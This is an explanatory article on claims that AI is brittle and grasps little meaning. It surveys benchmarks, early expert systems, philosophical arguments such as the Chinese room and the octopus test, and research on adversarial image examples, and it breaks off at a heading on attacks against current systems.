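# Brittleness and limited semantic understanding in AI compared with human intelligence

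## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) has long had a reputation for brittleness. A system that performs well can fail after a change that would not trouble a person. Many researchers think these failures occur because AI understands little of what its words and images mean, and some conclude that nobody should trust it with ethical or high-stakes decisions.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. On October 26 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step, for 24 days. The project produced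 about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A Lean proof must include even the trivial steps that a proof for human readers skips, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, so an argument that merely sounds right will not pass. Yet frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, still miss some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

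It is hard to say what either fact proves until one notices that the critics are making three claims:

1. AI systems are more brittle than people.
2. AI systems grasp less of what their inputs mean than people do.
3. These gaps make AI systems unfit for ethical or high-stakes decisions.

Any of the claims about brittleness, semantic understanding and decisions can be true while the others are false. Brittleness means failing after a change to the input or setting that should not matter to the task. Researchers usually test for it with a meaning-preserving change, such as a new name in an arithmetic problem, which leaves the correct answer the same. Because the claim compares machines with people, both have to be tested on the same change. Semantic understanding means grasping what words, images or situations are about and what follows from them, as opposed to tracking patterns in their form.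 The claim about decisions is more practical and depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone would catch it, and how well the people who would otherwise decide perform.

Brittleness does not prove a lack of understanding, because a failure can arise at many stages of a task. Someone who knows what a clock is for can misread one across a dim room. Similarly, a model that miscounts steaming mugs may understand "steam" but fail to detect faint wisps of vapour. An investigator has to rule out such explanations before concluding that the model lacks understanding. The pattern of errors can help. If the answers depend on a question's wording and not on what it is about, a lack of understanding becomes a more likely explanation.

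Robustness, the opposite of brittleness, does not prove that a system understands. A thermostat can hold a room at the right temperature for years, whatever the colour of the walls. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2020) asks how a thermostat's representation of temperature differs from a true understanding of what it represents. Robustness is still some evidence of understanding, because a shallow rule can easily survive one kind of change but is less likely to survive as the changes grow more varied.

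Part of the trouble is the word "understanding". Mitchell's article reports on a workshop that she and two colleagues organised at the Santa Fe Institute in October 2018, where thirty researchers from fields including robotics, animal behaviour and philosophy discussed what understanding is. They listed things that accompany it in people and animals but did not propose a definition. The list included a basic sense of how objects behave, the ability to carry an idea over to a new situation, and some knowledge of one's own thinking. One participant suggested a test for the concept of jumping. The machine should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people. A system could pass some parts of this test and fail others. Another participant doubted that understanding is one thing, and said that those who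 think it is should provide evidence from human psychology and neuroscience. If the second participant is right, there is no single answer to whether a system understands, and it is more useful to ask which of these abilities it has.

The claim about decisions is less directly connected to understanding and brittleness. A swindler understands his victims very well but shouldn't be trusted for that reason, and a brittle tool can be safe if its user knows where it fails.

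### How the systems learn

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. In an image classifier, the bottom layer receives the pixels of a photograph as numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers and passes them up, and the top layer outputs the answer, such as a dog's breed. Developers train the network on photographs that people have labelled. A training program measures the error in the network's answer, and an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how to change each weight to make the right label more probable next time.

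The procedure contains no description of a dog. It strengthens whatever pattern in the pixels goes with the right label, whether or not the developers had that pattern in mind. Mitchell's 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern that gives right answers on the training or test data but is not what the task is about.

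A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over vast quantities of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further to hold a conversation and follow instructions, in part by having people choose the best of several responses. A reasoning model is also trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

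Researchers disagree about whether all this gives a model any grasp of meaning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network cannot predict text well without "learning a world model", an internal representation of how some part of the world is laid out and changes, which the network can use for prediction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had written a year earlier that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their worry is close to an older one about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. The training procedure does not settle the disagreement, because it rewards correct predictions, which a model might reach through a rich picture of the world, many shortcuts, or a mixture that varies by topic.

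### What a test score can show

Researchers mostly measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items meant to gauge one ability. GSM-8K, for example, has more than eight thousand grade-school arithmetic word problems. The usual score is the share of items a system gets right. Some researchers run each item several times and report pass@k, the share of items solved at least once in k attempts, or pass^k, the share solved in all k attempts. These two scores can differ greatly. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each item and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

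Any such score measures performance, while competence is the general ability that the test is meant to measure. The standard warning against confusing the two is the story of Clever Hans, which Mitchell tells in a 2026 podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Asked for 14 plus 12, he tapped 26 times, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, and also when the questioner did not know the answer. The second failure is more revealing because only the questioner's knowledge had changed. People had been giving some unconscious signal when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had a real and rather impressive competence in reading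 that signal, but not in arithmetic.

In a modern counterpart that Mitchell describes, an AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers well, even when researchers withheld the diagrams. Something in the wording of the questions was enough to reveal the answers. A system can also do well because it remembers problems from its training. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before then and much worse on later ones. The Yale Review presents this as a strong indication that the model had seen the earlier problems in training. Some benchmarks, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore use tasks intended to be new to the system. Researchers call material out of distribution when it is unlike the data a system was trained on. But outsiders seldom know what data the largest models were trained on, and Mitchell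 admits that she is no longer sure how to talk about transfer to new tasks "when something's been trained on everything".

Performance can understate competence as well as overstate it. A student may do well in an examination by memorising a solution without learning the principle behind it, and a student who knows the principle may freeze and do badly. Low scores therefore need controls as much as high ones do. Pfungst's method works for both, because the tester keeps the task the same, removes one possible explanation at a time, and sees whether the result changes.

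### From expert systems to "jagged intelligence"

The complaint that AI is brittle predates language models by decades. An early target was expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called nearly all of them brittle, meaning that they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually did not recognise their own limits. Its example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about level with experts in bacterial disease. But it could not represent illness or death. Told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died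 long before then.

McCarthy used "brittleness" for a somewhat different problem from the one researchers now measure. MYCIN lacked a highly relevant fact, that untreated diarrhoea would kill the patient first. Later tests mostly stay within the task and change something that should make no difference. Anecdotes about expert systems are therefore weak evidence about how a current model responds to rewording. McCarthy also treated trust in a program as a separate question from whether it had common sense. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limitations.

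Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, tied brittleness more directly to meaning. Their example was a medical rule: if the doctor asks whether the patient has some condition and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule fails if the patient lies, misremembers or mishears the question. A human reader easily supplies those exceptions, but the program cannot, because for it the rule might as well read "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C)". They called this a "knowledge illusion", since the rule made sense to the people who wrote it only because they already knew what doctors, patients and symptoms were. Their remedy was Cyc, a project to write down the common knowledge that people take for granted and connect every technical term to it. Two decades later, *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, including Lenat, 2006) still illustrated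 the problem with a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given a rusty 1969 Chevrolet as its patient. In another of its examples, a program approved a car loan for an applicant who claimed to be 18 and to have held the same job for twenty years.

In 1986 the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota wrote the most quoted statement of the problem: "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning." The same essay contains a complaint, reproduced by the blogger Patrick Durusau, that AI researchers had begun to praise the role of context but were still trying to build machines that see by imitating cameras.

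Mitchell took up Rota's phrase in a *New York Times* essay of November 2018, by which time neural networks had displaced hand-written rules. She gave examples of their errors, such as a phone transcribing "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man" and Google Translate rendering a pig's pen as a writing pen. In the reprinted version, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, Mitchell (2019) concludes from such errors that the programs do not understand their inputs in any humanlike way, and therefore warns that the greatest danger lies in trusting them too much and giving them too much autonomy. Her argument depends mostly on the claim about understanding, which she soon put more cautiously. In 2018 she wrote that the lack of understanding "renders" programs susceptible to unexpected errors. In her 2020 report on the workshop, she wrote that it "may underlie" their limitations,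 and researchers were still debating whether more data or larger networks would be enough to remove them.

Larger networks and more data have since achieved a great deal. In 2018 Mitchell was certain that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short. Asked in 2026 what had surprised her most, she told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human-made language and images could bring the field to where it is. She still makes the criticism, but today's systems do very hard things well, and "brittle" alone no longer describes them.

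The newer term is "jagged intelligence", which describes systems that do very hard tasks but fail some easy ones. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces it to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on July 25, 2024. Karpathy's example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick replied that he and his colleagues had used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

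Rota's barrier suggests a line between people and machines. Jaggedness describes a pattern of results without explaining its cause, so people can use the word whether or not they think machines understand anything. Jaggedness also matters for trust. Among people, as The Yale Review notes, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, which is part of why employers and licensing boards can rely on examinations. That inference is much weaker with AI, so a computer-checked proof is poor evidence that the same model will count the mugs correctly.

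## Philosophical arguments about whether machines can grasp meaning

An AI system's uneven performance is consistent with several accounts of what goes on inside it. Some philosophers and linguists think performance hardly matters, because a computer program, or a system that learns only from text, could not grasp meaning however well it performed. Their arguments differ widely in which systems they rule out.

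### The Chinese room

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle objected to "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, but not to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man found his hamburger burned and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, a detail the story did not include.

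Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He does not know that he is receiving stories and questions, or that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument is then short:

1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
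2. He understands no Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. So running the program is not enough.

According to the systems reply, the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the program fails to understand it. On this view, Searle, the man in the room, is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rule book and scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

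This answer is weaker than it sounds, because a defender can say that the memorised program is a second system, which shares Searle's brain but not his knowledge. Searle replies that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but that is the point in dispute. His fairer complaint is that his opponents believe in the second system only because the right answers come out. Both sides end up relying on intuition, which may be unreliable at the scale of a modern model. A man working by hand through GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at one multiplication a second, would need more than 5,000 years to produce a single word.

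The robot reply adds a camera, arms and legs, so that the symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that understanding takes more than shuffling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Again, a defender can say that the connections belong to the robot, and that Searle is wrong to look for understanding in himself rather than in the robot.

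Searle believed that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, and that anything with the same causal powers could understand too. But he denied that a program could supply those powers, even one that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, so his argument applies to neural networks as well as hand-written rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's broader target as functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. Functionalists will reject Searle's conclusion, and the thought experiment gives them little independent reason to change their minds.

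Searle's Chinese room argument describes a system that never makes a mistake, so it gives no reason to expect brittleness. A model's failure when someone rewords a question therefore does not support the argument.

### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's complaint into a problem that an engineer might solve. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown symbol would lead only to other unknown symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Cryptologists can decipher lost languages because they already know a language and a good deal about the world. A program that handles symbols purely by their shape has neither kind of knowledge. People can interpret its symbols, but the meanings are in their heads, just as they are when people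 read a book. Harnad concludes that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

His proposed solution starts with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a creature needs an internal copy of the shapes they cast on its retina. To recognise something as a horse, it needs a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" then attaches to the output of the detector. Once a basic stock of words is grounded in this way, others can be learned from definitions. For example, somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

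Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accordingly stress that his problem is narrower than Searle's and applies only to symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules. A language model that learns only from text fits neither half of his scheme very well, because it has the kind of learning mechanism Harnad wanted but receives words instead of sensory input. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded in the same way as Harnad's symbols.

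### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the grounding problem directly to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

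"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time, O learns to predict B's replies and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

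O handles small talk well, because a reply about someone's day only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" to messages of this sort, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Any meaning in the reply comes from A's interpretation. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and O does not know what to say.

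The argument behind the story is this:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form gets no direct information about what is outside.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work it out.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's argument depends mainly on the claim that form carries too little information to learn meaning from. Lack of direct contact does not settle the question, since a detective can learn about a burglar he has never seen from what the burglar left behind. In their thought experiment, an octopus, O, learns English only by intercepting messages between two islanders, A and B. They are right that O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. But when A asks for help fending off a bear, A needs only useful words. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2,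 a 2019 language model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better with such requests, and they were trained on far more text about bears than O could have seen from two islanders. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant because people keep having new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But that assumes O can only memorise, and whether a network finds something more general is part of the dispute.

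Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller admit that high accuracy from such a system would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means that good performance could never count against their conclusion, which then depends on their definition of meaning.

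Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java programs on the website GitHub could not learn to run one, because it never sees what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state the output that a given input should produce. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests would provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. Ordinary text contains plenty of similar material, such as lab reports and chess games with the results attached, so it is hard to separate pure form from text that provides some grounding.

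### Meaning without direct contact

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning as reference to objects. People understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" although there could not be one. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and we would still recognise it as a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter for delivery. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery.

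Text might reveal the relations between concepts because people who have those concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements reveal gravity. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models have the full human concepts. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what one looks like, but people also meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O. On this view, understanding is a matter of degree, as we usually take it to be in people.

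Harnad could object that a web of relations among ungrounded words is only a better dictionary. Relations of similarity are also not enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the traditional theory requires sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine. A model that places "bought" near "sold" has learned something, but it must also work out who ends up with the goods. The theory looks most plausible for logical words. Someone grasps "and" if they can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and can infer both A and B from "A and B". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even a model's "and" is meaningless.

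Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that words need a link to the world in order to refer, but that each speaker need not establish that link. Suppose that ants accidentally trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that a student named Luke texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke's only information about Peano is one mistaken sentence that he read. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, even though his beliefs fit Gödel, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

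A model trained on a sentence receives more than bare shapes, because the words have a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which counts in favour of their belonging. But a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has one.

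Even if the reply succeeds, it credits a model with little understanding. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Semantic understanding also includes grasping what follows from a situation, which nobody gains just by picking up a name. Mandelkern and Linzen show that words can refer without sensory contact, which defeats one objection to machine understanding but does not establish that machines understand.

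### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever argues that a system needs a world model to predict well. In a 2022 interview with Spencer Greenberg, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, he gave the example of a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argued that a system that could predict the name well would have to understand something significant about the plot. In March 2023, he made the point more generally to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next piece of text well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it.

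The argument assumes that sufficiently good prediction requires understanding and that actual models predict that well. The first premise is plausible if the standard for "sufficiently good" is high enough, but the second is harder to establish. Training rewards average accuracy, and the culprit's name is one word in a detective novel of perhaps 80,000, so a model could predict nearly all the others without following the plot. It might also get the name right by favouring the least suspicious character, or because it was trained on a review that gives away the ending. Sutskever himself told Greenberg that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas prediction is easy to measure.

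He later said in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." This gap makes it risky to infer humanlike understanding from good prediction. It does not refute his earlier argument, however, since a model could grasp the reality behind familiar kinds of text and do badly elsewhere.

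### Language, bodies and stakes

Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), accept that a system that learns to predict the right answers to puzzles must acquire real skills and "some genuine understanding", because any puzzle has few right answers and countless wrong ones. But they argue that language carries only a small part of what people know. It can state relations between distinct things well, but it conveys irregular shapes and the movements needed to surf a wave poorly. Reading a musical score, hearing the music and being able to play it are all different. People can make do with ambiguous sentences because they share so much unspoken knowledge. A system that learns from language alone would resemble a student who has picked up the jargon but does not know what he is talking about.

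Some of Browning and LeCun's supporting examples have not held up. They wrote that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it could remember only about a paragraph. But GPT-3 could already take in about 2,000 words, and AI agents have since produced millions of lines of checked mathematics. Models evidently gained far more practical skill than they expected, either from text or from later training. Their point about surfing still holds, but it supports the narrower conclusion that models lack certain kinds of knowledge.

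The argument from embodiment also has a modest version and a sweeping one. On this view, a model that has never felt a tickle can use the word but cannot understand it, because understanding it means connecting it with a sensation. This is persuasive for "tickle" but less so for "mortgage". Even with sensations, a doctor who has never had a kidney stone may understand them better than most patients do. Bender and Koller add evidence from childhood. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker but not from television or radio, and toddlers learn more words when adults name whatever the child is already looking at. These findings show how children learn, but they do not rule out other ways of learning.

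Other critics think machines lack a stake in the outcome. The Hedgehog Review's *The Word Made Lifeless* complains that text generators feel no urgency in their search for words and no pangs of conscience when the words sound shallow. One could argue from this that models' words are empty, because a speaker who means something must care whether it is true or what it will do, and models do not care. But this confuses sincerity with comprehension. A bored interpreter at a trade hearing may understand every word and not care at all. Caring could still matter indirectly, since a creature that suffers for its mistakes has a reason to check its beliefs, and moral words may be a special case.

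In Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably agree that his words refer to the world outside. But some of our willingness to credit him with meaning may come from knowing that he is a human being who wants to get out.

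### Systems that learn from more than text

Developers train many current systems on images and video as well as text, and some models control robots. Google DeepMind announced one of these, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026, and reported that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

The octopus argument does not cover systems that learn from text and other data, such as captioned images. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. One of their examples was a model trained on many photographs and much text but nothing to connect the two, and captions provide that connection. Browning and LeCun's claim is likewise about training on language alone, and they think neural networks are especially good at picking up patterns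 that are hard to put into words. Searle's position does not change, since he had already rejected the robot reply in 1980.

For Harnad, cameras would be a start toward grounding a machine's symbols in the world. Robotics researchers have worked on the symbol grounding problem for decades, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) reports that one of them, Luc Steels, considered it solved to some extent. But Harnad's detectors have to respond to the features that define a category, and a camera does not guarantee that. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers had learned from real photographs, yet its label "malignant" was partly tied to the rulers. A robot arm also does not give a machine the feeling of a tickle or a reason to care about car parts.

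### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, whereas the arguments above treat it as one thing that a machine can have, cannot have, or has to some degree. They describe human understanding as relying on compact models of cause and effect that need little data, such as those that took astronomy from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. Language models instead store statistical relations on a scale that no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call these relations "spurious" if they produce the same abilities, or new ones. They mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a possible case of a nonhuman kind of understanding. On this view,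 statistical models would do best on problems where a great deal of knowledge has been recorded, and people would do best where data are scarce but causes are clear.

The proposal that AI systems may have a different kind of understanding would explain their uneven results, and it fits the doubts raised at the Santa Fe workshop about whether understanding is a single thing. But any success could then count as some kind of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor offer a way to evaluate it. Without either, the proposal cannot be used to tell whether a particular system has a different kind of understanding or only a large collection of shortcuts.

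### What argument can settle

A 2022 survey asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Some of that disagreement is about what "understand" means. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still give different answers if one thinks understanding must include sensation and the other thinks it requires only the right inferences.

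Philosophical argument can make people specify which sense of "understanding" they mean, and it can rule out some quick inferences. Searle is right that fluent answers do not by themselves prove understanding, and Mandelkern and Linzen are right that learning from text does not by itself prevent a model's words from referring to things. No test of behaviour will decide between Searle and the functionalists, because they disagree about what perfect behaviour would show.

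Other disagreements are about facts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick holds that researchers should study models' representations, rather than rely on thought experiments alone, to settle whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill likewise think researchers must examine how a system's internal states relate to each other. Experiments can also test whether a model that fluently uses "postage stamp" draws the right conclusions about an unfamiliar kind of stamp, and whether it still does so when someone rewords the question.

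## Image experiments: small changes and misleading cues

Researchers first measured brittleness in neural networks precisely by using images, because they could change each pixel of a photograph by a chosen amount and show the altered picture to people as well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network had classified correctly and searched for very small changes that would make it fail. The altered pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples, looked the same to people, but the network labelled a school bus and a dog, among other things, as ostriches. The pictures often also fooled a second network with a different design or different training photographs.

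### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of pixel values in the original image, and x' is the altered list. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇L contains one number for each pixel, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. The attacker therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Back-propagation computes the gradient, as it does in training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

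To see why such small steps matter, take a very simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive it answers "cat", and otherwise "dog". Suppose that it has 1,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, that its weights have an average size of 0.1, and that ε is 0.01. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change takes about 0.001 off the total, and together they take off

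1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

A picture that scored 0.6 and was classified as a cat now scores −0.4 and is classified as a dog, though no input changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.1, they would typically shift the total by only about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000), which is why a little camera noise has so little effect.

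Real networks have many layers and are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same arithmetic to apply. In their best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda, correctly, with 58% confidence. After a change about as small as an ordinary image file can record, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Adversarial examples are a very clear case of brittleness, since no person can see that the image has changed. They are also a worst case, because the attacker picks the most damaging change from a vast number of possible ones, and a camera does not select for damage. They show how badly a network can fail under deliberate attack, but they are weak evidence of how often it will fail on ordinary photographs.

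### Patterns that people cannot see

For several years most researchers treated adversarial examples as a kind of bug. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. They went through it as follows:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
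2. Make tiny adversarial changes until an existing network calls the picture a cat.
3. Label the picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog to anyone.
4. Train a new network from scratch on thousands of such pictures.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

A person who learned from this training set would learn nonsense, but the new network got 63% of the ordinary photographs right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, each class always took the label of the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 44%. It could only have learned the true classes from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that people don't see but that also occur in ordinary photographs of those classes.

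Given this finding, whether the network is brittle depends on its task. If the task is to see what a person sees in a photograph, the adversarial change should not matter, and the network is brittle. But developers trained the network only to predict labels, and the invisible pattern is good evidence for that task until someone alters it. Similarly, a dog that tells two identical sweaters apart by smell will go to the wrong one if somebody swaps the smells, but this would hardly show that the dog had learned nothing about sweaters. The network's failure does show that its category "cat" differs from ours, even when the two agree on every photograph in the test.

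Not all adversarial examples work this way. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. Some failures therefore come from real patterns and others from errors in what the network learned, and an altered picture does not show which.

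### How people respond

Small changes to a picture can also mislead people who see it only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, then showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes, and their mistakes tended toward the class the attack targeted. As a control, the experimenters turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This altered the picture just as much but caused fewer mistakes, so the effect did not come from blurring or noise alone.

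Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and showed people two copies of a photograph, for example of a vase, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. People showed only a slight preference between the two vases, whereas the same sort of change may lead a network to classify a vase as a cat with near certainty.

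The comparison somewhat favors humans. An attacker can use a network's gradient to target its weakest point, but nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so people face only attacks built for something else. Human vision also has weak points. Harvard Medicine's *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* describes the work of Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher who asked radiologists to count nodules in lung scans. Most of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the scan. This was a failure of attention rather than a response to an invisible change, and an image classifier might well not share it.

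### Attacks on current systems

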